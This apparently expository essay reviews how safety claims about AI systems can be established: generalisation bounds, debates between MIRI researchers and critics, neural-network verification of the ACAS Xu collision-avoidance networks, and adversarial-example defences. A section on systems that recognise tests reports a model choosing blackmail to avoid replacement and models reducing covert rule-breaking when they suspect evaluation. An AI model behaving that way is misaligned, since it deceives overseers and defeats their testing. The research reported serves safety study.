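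Later bounds use properties of the particular trained network. One way is to choose, before training, a code that describes every possible network in bits and gives simple networks short descriptions. If the trained network's description is b bits long, b · ln 2 replaces ln N in the formula. A network that fits 50,000 examples and has a 5,000-bit description provably has an error rate of at most 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes usually needs at least 166,000 bits to store them, which raises the limit to 230 percent, so the bound now distinguishes the two cases.

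In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved a related bound for a network with 471,000 parameters that distinguishes the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The bound limited the error rate to at most 16 percent with high confidence, while the error rate measured on test pictures was about 3 percent. With random labels, where no guarantee better than chance is possible, the bound was above 100 percent. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to large language models in 2024.

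Bounds like these are *non-vacuous*, meaning they limit the error to less than guessing would give. They often apply to a compressed network or, like Dziugaite and Roy's, to one with random noise added to its parameters. Fresh test data are still better for checking a single network. If a network mislabels 3.4 percent of 10,000 new pictures, simple statistics put the upper limit on its error rate at about 3.7 percent. The bounds are more useful for explaining why training works at all. They assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they don't address Yudkowsky's worry about context change.

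### Theoretical justification and transparent internals

Evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of test cases has to come from the system's internal workings. The group discussed whether AI research was already moving toward that kind of evidence.

Yudkowsky thought researchers first look for algorithms that work and only then try to interpret them. If that is hard, they give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt described theory and practice as interleaved. In his account, people usually start with some theoretical reason to try a method, then develop the theory further if the method works. They also have to understand a system to some extent to debug it. Batch normalization, whose first explanation failed when researchers tested it, fits Steinhardt's description well.

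Yudkowsky replied that a theoretical justification does not make an algorithm's internals transparent, since a theory can explain why the algorithm should learn well without showing what it has learned. His example was the decision tree, which applies a series of tests to its input. People can read a single tree, but methods that combine many trees, which also have good theoretical support, are harder to read. Steinhardt wasn't sure that combining trees made much difference, since even one tree is hard to read if each of its tests is a complicated formula.

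Yudkowsky also described a loan system that isn't allowed to use race but learns to use something correlated with it. He had once suggested this hypothetical case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and said that something like it had since happened. A theorem about the training algorithm wouldn't have revealed the problem, but inspecting what the system had learned might have.

Amodei called transparency the central point of the disagreement. Karnofsky split the disagreement into two questions, how hard transparency would be and how much developers would care about it. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out to be easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. He also thought that neural networks had fallen out of favor and that people now preferred methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Steinhardt immediately corrected him, saying that neural networks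 were "the hottest thing around".

Karnofsky had a different reason for not starting with theory. He thought the philosophical problems were real and extremely hard, perhaps harder than Yudkowsky did, so he wanted to work on them later with the help of more advanced AI. He said the right laboratory was one where researchers could poke at an actual system. Yudkowsky objected that AI might improve too quickly to leave time for this, and that a system capable of helping with such problems might already be unsafe. They disagreed about timing, so neither a proof nor a test could have settled the matter in 2013.

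The two sides shared some practical aims. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of a January 2014 conversation, Steinhardt said he would present AI safety to other researchers as a matter of avoiding unacceptable software errors, since people increasingly rely on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs".

### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power first

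In 2015 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, published a fuller case for starting with theory. He proposed working on the problems that people still couldn't solve if the task were far simpler, for example if they had unlimited computing power. One of his examples was Shannon's solution to chess, which assumed such power. He didn't expect anyone to run solutions of this kind, but he thought that finding them produces the concepts that practical programs need.

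Soares called extensive testing essential but not sufficient. In a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, an evolutionary search was supposed to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the circuit board's tracks as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the experimenters had tested designs on a simulated board that left out radio waves, no number of tests would have exposed such a flaw.

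His main example is the problem of programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The computer controls robots and factories, and we can ignore any harm it does.

If a sealed box gave out a score, we would know in principle how to write a program to maximize it. The program would treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict what it has observed, and give more weight to the shorter ones. Then it would choose the actions for which the remaining hypotheses predict the highest score. It would need only the predicted scores, so it would never have to examine how a hypothesis works. But if the box can be opened, the program's best plan is probably to open it and change the score.

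The program receives no score for diamond, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own world model and count the right kind of bonds. Soares argued that nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power. The program would also have to recognise diamond if its world model changed, for example after it discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

A similar problem came up in the 2013 conversation. Yudkowsky asked for a design for an agent that pursues a goal but has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads an input and always stops if the input is 1, a property that programmers can prove with fairly standard methods. Yudkowsky objected that this describes the machine the agent runs on, and that the agent could still put a hand between a person and the button. The proof would be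 correct, but its specification would leave out what people care about. Steinhardt accepted that the harder version was an important problem, but thought that researchers had to solve several other problems first.

These examples show that some problems aren't just due to a lack of computing power. It is less clear that researchers must solve them before building anything. Today's language models use the word "diamond" sensibly although nobody defined it for them in terms of atoms, so a system can learn a usable concept from data. But a powerful search for ways to make as much diamond as possible, guided by such a concept, might still settle on something people wouldn't call diamond.

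### Two replies

In 2017 the head of technical AI safety research at one of MIRI's funders published a detailed assessment. He agreed that existing mathematical descriptions of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about any advanced AI system they couldn't describe well enough to be confident in it. But he had found no case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The best-known such description, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, formalises the search through all hypotheses described above. Some researchers found AIXI inspiring, but nobody had used it for any of these purposes.

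He gave MIRI's programme about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced AI if it reached maturity and little other safety research took place. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10 percent. He preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to become cautious in unfamiliar situations. He also expected that a lack of theory would cause informative failures in weaker systems, though he accepted that some failures might appear only in very capable ones. He still wanted MIRI's work to continue at about its current size, because few others were doing it.

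Soares replied that he didn't expect the code of an advanced AI to need a literal proof of safety. He thought most serious flaws would stop a system from working, or make it misbehave so obviously that nobody would use it. He worried about small early decisions that are hard to undo. He compared them to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a choice from the early 1970s that still causes security holes.

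The second reply came from Paul Christiano, who worked on mathematical logic with MIRI in 2013. His *My research methodology* (2021) also starts with theory, but applies it to methods for training neural networks. He proposes a training method, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the method or drops it.

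One of these methods trains a model to predict what cameras will see after an action, asks people to rate the predicted videos, and searches for plans with high ratings. In Christiano's story, the model represents the world more accurately than the raters can. The search finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows pleasant but false footage, which people rate highly. Christiano didn't know whether this would happen, but he found the story plausible enough to reject the method as a solution to the worst case.

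He put the chance of finding a method that survives this process at 25 to 50 percent. Even if one were found, he expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw, not on a proof. He thought practical work would eventually need far more effort than theory and should proceed alongside it, partly because there was a good chance no big theoretical insight would come. His approach falls between the two positions Amodei had described in 2013. Like Yudkowsky, he considers situations that nobody can test yet, but he doesn't require a formal guarantee.

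### Systems that recognise tests

Researchers now have much of the laboratory Karnofsky wanted, and experiments in it have produced evidence of context change. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had given the test the higher probability 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and people scored 92 percent.

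A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour. In June 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment with a fictional company in which its model Claude Opus 4 could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. When asked to consider whether the situation was a test, the model chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. This doesn't prove that the model's conclusion caused the difference, since the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

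Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provided evidence of a causal effect later that year. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of such actions across their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But mentions of possibly being in a test also became more frequent in the model's written reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers changed the reasoning to increase these mentions, and more common when they reduced them. They concluded that the improvement might be partly due to the model recognizing the tests.

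If a system can distinguish tests from real use, a run of tests without failures no longer gives a reliable limit on its failure rate. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it classifies as real, but classifies only one test in 1,000 as real. It then misbehaves in one test in 100,000 and has a 97 percent chance of passing 3,000 trials. The usual calculation would put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000, while the true rate in use would be 1 in 100.

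The problem had begun to limit safety testing by early 2026. According to Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore didn't think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

These results support Yudkowsky's argument that a good record in tests may not carry over to real use. They also support Karnofsky's, because researchers found the problem by experimenting on systems that no theory had described, before it led to a catastrophe. Researchers could also intervene inside the network. In its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests and found that misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some cases. The strength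 of such a finding depends on the evidence that those patterns do represent the model's recognition of tests.

### What the participants did next

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares extended the argument about context change to theories. He compared testing an AI to making a man the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The man knows that the townspeople can still stop him, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with real power. A theory of how the AI thinks could help researchers design better tests, but the theory itself would first be properly tested when the AI had actual power. Newton's mechanics fitted almost every observation for two centuries, yet it gives wrong answers at speeds close to that of light. This objection also applies to the proofs that Yudkowsky wanted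 in 2013, since a proof about a system's reasoning depends on a theory of that reasoning.

Soares no longer thought that theory would be ready in time, and recommended that people stop building more capable systems. MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2024. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Yudkowsky called for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

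Most of the critics went on to work with real systems. In 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed distribution shift among five problems that researchers could study with existing methods. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and became its chief executive, and Karnofsky joined in 2025. Muehlhauser left MIRI to fund work on AI policy.

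In April 2025 Amodei returned to the subject he had called central in 2013. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that developers don't understand how today's AI systems work inside, and that this is a major source of risk. He set Anthropic the goal of being able, by 2027, to detect most problems in a model by examining its internals.

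## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

If a network is small enough, researchers can prove what it does for every input in a given range. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved some properties of neural networks built for ACAS Xu and found that other properties did not hold. They left open whether following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart.

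### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu was first a lookup table. Its designers modelled how encounters between two aircraft unfold, and a computer worked out a score for each possible action in millions of situations. Seven quantities describe a situation:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder (ρ)
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading (θ)
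- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own (ψ)
- the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder (v_own and v_int)
- the time until the two are no longer separated vertically (τ)
- the previous advice

The system gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the size of the full table at hundreds of gigabytes. Removing situations where the scores vary smoothly left 120 million situations and 600 million scores. This smaller table still takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

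They therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. Training with the usual squared error worked badly, because the best two scores are often close and a small error can swap them. When the table's advisory was a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72 to 74 percent of the time. A loss function that penalizes errors more if they favour the wrong advisory raised this agreement to 90 to 94 percent. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smooths out the jumps between neighbouring table entries.

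To speed up the calculation, the developers replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. Each has about 13,000 parameters, for a total of about 600,000, a thousandth as many as the numbers in the table.

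Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect record would only bound the failure rate at about 2 in a million, and could not rule out a small region of inputs where a network gives dangerous advice.

### One property, in words and in symbols

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the condition on the input is

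1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

An angle ψ of about 3.14 means that the two aircraft fly in opposite directions. In these networks the lowest score wins, so the condition on the output is

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

To prove the property, a verifier searches for an input that breaks it. Such an input would satisfy the first condition and give "clear of conflict" a score no higher than any of the other four. If no such input exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range.

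### How Reluplex searches

Apart from the ReLUs, everything in this question is linear. The *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts a variable that is outside its limits. It ends with values that satisfy every constraint or with a proof that none exist. Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", extends this method. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function, and corrects the mismatches one at a time.

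Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether y can be at least 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex begins with every variable at zero. Since y is too small, it raises y to 0.5 and also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second ReLU now has the input −0.5 and the output 0, which is correct. Every constraint now holds, so y can be at least 0.5, for example when x = 0.5.

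Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where a ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative, only if it has already tried to repair that ReLU five times. Katz and colleagues chose the number five by empirical tuning, and like the gaps in Shellsort, it affects only the speed. Reluplex also keeps narrowing the range of values each variable can take. If the range shows that a ReLU's input can't be negative, or can't be positive, Reluplex doesn't need to split on that ReLU. After splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, it often didn't need to split on any of the others.

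If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound and complete when it uses exact arithmetic.

### Why the problem is hard

Each ReLU has two cases, so 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. The network can't produce all of these because it has only five inputs. The 50 units in a layer divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million regions, so six layers allow at most about 10^38 combinations, still far too many to check one by one.

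A cleverer method might avoid checking them, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues showed this by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. The puzzle consists of variables that are true or false and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with three parts of which at least one must be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

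is 1 when this condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can calculate one such number for each of n conditions and add them up. The puzzle has a solution exactly if the network can output n. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. On the other hand, it is easy to check a proposed answer by running the network. Problems with both of these features are *NP-complete*.

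The translation must also ensure that each input is 0 or 1, and the published proof makes a mistake in this step. For a small number ε, Katz and colleagues require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, and claim that this forces x to be close to 0 or 1. But x = 0.5 also meets the requirement, since it gives 0. The theorem still holds, because a different expression can restrict the inputs correctly. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at both ends and positive in between, so requiring it to be at most 0 leaves only the values 0 and 1.

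### What the experiments found

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks were easier to verify. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. The table lists the results for all ten properties and the total time for the cases that Reluplex settled.

| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timed out | 110 |
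| 2. Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear" is not the worst option | 36 | 1 holds, 35 fail | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead, approaching | Not "clear" | 42 | All hold | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, slower, moving away | Not "clear" | 42 | All hold | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | "Clear" | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
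| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away | "Clear" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

For the third property, Reluplex split about 52,000 times over 42 networks, or roughly 1,240 times per network.

The two failures had different causes. Checking property 8 exposed an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed for 35 networks because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score if the aircraft is already turning. This behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the specification was at fault. Nobody had noticed the problem until the verifier produced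 counterexamples.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five input points. At one of them, changing each input value by up to 0.05 on the network's scale could change the advisory, but they proved that changes of 0.025 or less could not.

### Bounds and branching

Most of the work in today's fastest verifiers is calculating bounds. Suppose we want to prove that the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU a range from 0 to 1, so it shows only that y is at most 2.

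One way to do better is to split on the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, y = x, and otherwise y = −x, so y is at most 1 in both cases. Another way needs no split. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x's cancel because each bound, unlike an interval, is still a formula in x.

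In general, if a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. A verifier can replace every ReLU with such a pair of lines, and work back through the layers until it has bounds that depend only on the network's inputs. This is called a *linear relaxation*. Some verifiers choose the α's by gradient ascent, the same kind of method that trains networks. Every choice gives a true bound, so a bad one makes the bound looser but never wrong.

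Linear bounds alone are often too loose. For the network from the first section, ReLU(a − b) + b with a and b between 0 and 1, the linear upper bound is (a − b + 1)/2 + b, or (a + b + 1)/2. This reaches 1.5 when a and b are both 1, so we still have to split on the sign of a − b to prove the true maximum of 1.

*Branch and bound* combines the two ideas. The verifier first calculates linear bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the problem, either at one ReLU or by dividing the range of an input, and calculates new bounds for each part. These are usually tighter, because the split removes one approximation and narrows other ranges. The verifier discards every part where the new bounds prove the property and splits the rest again, while searching for a counterexample. Once it has split on every ReLU in a part, that part is linear and the verifier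 can solve it exactly. As in alpha-beta pruning, the order of the splits affects how much work the verifier has to do but not the answer.

### The 2026 competition

An annual competition tests verifiers on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round, which had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

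The ACAS Xu networks are now among the easy problems. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The property holds in 139 problems and fails in 47. A deliberately simple tool that calculates linear bounds and looks for counterexamples, but never branches, settled 92 problems.

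Many problems concern the local robustness of an image classifier. Others concern the maintenance of aircraft parts, the limits of a power grid or the error of a network that looks up database entries. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the properties to be checked cover changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. On a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters, the best tools settled 20 of 21 problems, but these networks have only five inputs.

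Even small networks can be hard to verify. The best tool settled 38 of 60 robustness problems on much smaller image classifiers, although researchers had trained those classifiers to be easy to verify. The people who proposed the problems deliberately included many difficult cases, so such figures don't show how often a verifier would succeed on a typical picture. The designers of the competition's vision transformers kept them to about 70,000 parameters so that tools could verify them. For larger classifiers, randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for a version of the classifier that averages over random noise.

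### When verifiers are wrong

Tools in the competition earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce an input that showed it. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results from a tool called Agate, whose developer partly blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and even α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample, which is a less dangerous mistake than declaring a false property true.

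A team at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, but a low error count is weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because organisers usually notice a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, another entrant, is unsound by design because it bases its "holds" answers on sampled outputs and a search for extremes, yet it had only two incorrect results.

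To catch more errors, the competition includes networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. It also includes networks built from 3-SAT problems with known answers, and these networks have an extra output that rules out values between 0 and 1. It would be better if verifiers gave a proof with every "holds" answer, so that an independent program could check it. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

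### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Reluplex uses *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds 10^−6. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

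The network on an aircraft also rounds its calculations, so even an error-free proof about real numbers may not apply to it exactly. Its output can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A property that requires this sum to be at most 0.6 may therefore hold on one machine and fail on another that runs the same network but adds in a different order.

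Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions slightly. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, because one tool could prove the exact property while another found an input that violated only the loosened version. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed software version. If the output missed the required value by no more than 10^−4, the tool still got its points, but the result didn't count against tools that had reported the property as true. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software rounds too.

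A verifier can account for its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Proving a tighter bound than the property requires also leaves room for the network's rounding. In the tiny example we needed y ≤ 1.5 and proved y ≤ 1, so the property still holds if rounding changes the output by less than 0.5. This doesn't work close to the point where two advisories have equal scores, because even a very small error there can change the advice.

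### Whether the properties mean safe flight

The proved properties describe what a network advises at one moment, not what happens to the aircraft afterwards. In the third property, the intruder is at most 1,800 feet away and the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for even a strong turn to move an aircraft 25 feet sideways. A network could satisfy this property and still give its first warning much too late.

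The ten properties also do not ensure that the networks match the table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 percent of situations where the table entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it was a turn. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as a strong turn in place of a weak one. The tables are also larger than the one Julian and colleagues describe, so the networks may have learned from different data. Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the tables without loss, which would avoid approximation.

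To prove that aircraft stay apart, we need a mathematical model of how they move, and must verify it together with the network. One method is to find a set of states that contains no collisions and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step of advice and movement, then by induction aircraft that start there never collide. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind for simple control tasks, with two to six numbers describing the state. The best tools settled all 12, proving the property in six and disproving it in the other six.

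Another set of problems concerns the stability of a small drone with four rotors. To make verification easier, these problems use a small network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion in place of the equations themselves. A proof about the network applies to the drone only if someone also bounds the difference between their behavior. Safety proposals that rely on a world model face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

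In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to check whether they could be reached from a safe distance. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately and an intruder that only flies straight, all of which favour the system. The attempt to prove safety failed, and after refining the cells they found encounters in which the original networks steer the aircraft into a collision. Katz and colleagues had proved that these same early prototypes never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead.

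## Image classifiers: defences found by trial and error and defences with a proof

Exact verification is rarely feasible for a large image classifier, which can take more than 150,000 numbers as input, compared with five for each aircraft network. Researchers have tried two ways of protecting image classifiers against small, deliberate changes to a picture. Some developed defences by trial and error and tested them against known attacks. Others designed classifiers for which they could prove that no sufficiently small change alters the answer.

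### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the groups of Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy with discovering adversarial examples independently. Such changes rarely occur by chance, so tests with random noise don't reveal them. Attackers usually find them with the gradient, which training uses to adjust the network's parameters and reduce the error. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to change the picture so that the error increases.

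People measure the size of a change in two main ways, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The first is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 means that no value changes by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The second is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that it labels correctly, both unaltered and after any change within the limit. *Measured* robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a particular set of attacks, and this can be too high because a better attack may exist. *Certified* robust accuracy counts only the pictures proved to be safe from every change within the limit. It can understate robust accuracy, since the attempt to find a proof may fail for a picture that is safe.

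### Nine defences, tested again

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from papers just accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network's parameters, and none offered a proof. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set on changes to the image. Used on their own, the six kept 0 to 9 percent accuracy under attack, and the seventh kept 55 percent.

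The defences had done well in their original tests because those tests relied on attacks that follow the gradient, and all seven made the gradient useless. Some included a step without a meaningful gradient, such as rounding. Others altered the picture or the network at random, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. A third kind put the picture through such a long calculation that the gradient vanished or became enormous. Adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by estimating the gradient in other ways.

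One defence rewrote every colour value as a row of ones and zeros and also trained the network on adversarial examples. Its inventors measured an accuracy of 80 percent under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 percent, well below the 47 percent achieved by training on adversarial examples alone. The inventors' own results gave reason to doubt the 80 percent figure, because adversarial examples made for a different network had reduced the accuracy to 67 percent, and an attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Athalye and colleagues also carried out a stronger attack on another defence, which its inventors had dismissed as "computationally impossible", and the accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

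As with the Go adversaries, one successful attack refutes a defence, but no number of failed attacks proves it safe.

### Adversarial training

The two defences that held up both used *adversarial training*, and the stronger one came from Aleksander Madry and colleagues. At each step, their training algorithm searches for the permitted change to each picture that increases the error most, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed pictures. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that minimize

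average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is a picture, y its correct label and δ the change. The search for the worst δ is only approximate, so the algorithm minimizes an underestimate of the true worst-case error, and there is no guarantee for the trained network.

The public ranking RobustBench compares such defences under the same attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it uses a standard combination of four attacks called AutoAttack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that they exclude defences that lack useful gradients, use randomness or run an optimization loop. Much the same features had misled the original tests in 2018. Croce and colleagues say that such defences, when they have no provable guarantee, often hinder gradient-based attacks without making a network much more robust.

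The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% | – |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | – |
| Highest-ranked entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| Network trained for verification, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

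The highest-ranked entry uses adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. All 98 defended models that *VanillaBench* counts in this category date from 2018 to 2024.

The network trained for verification has a true robust accuracy between 32.24 and 32.64 percent on these test pictures. The highest-ranked entry's 73.71 percent is only an upper limit, and better attacks have lowered such figures before. A defence from 2021 scored 71.28 percent against AutoAttack, but another attack reduced this to 64.20 percent, and four published defences on the list now have less than 2 percent. Still, the best entry's figure has stood for about two years on a ranking open to stronger attacks, which is reasonable evidence that the defence resists known attacks.

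Defences of language models have largely followed the same pattern. In 2025, a group that included Nicholas Carlini got past most of the 12 published defences it tested by adapting its attacks to each one.

### A vote over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) instead built a provably robust classifier out of an ordinary one. *Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of a picture and adds fresh random noise to each. The noise changes each colour value independently, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An ordinary network, the base network, labels every copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

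Suppose the base network labels a noisy copy of a picture x "dog" with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier also answers "dog" for every picture within a straight-line distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. An attacker could use this distance to change a single colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each, and the answer would remain "dog".

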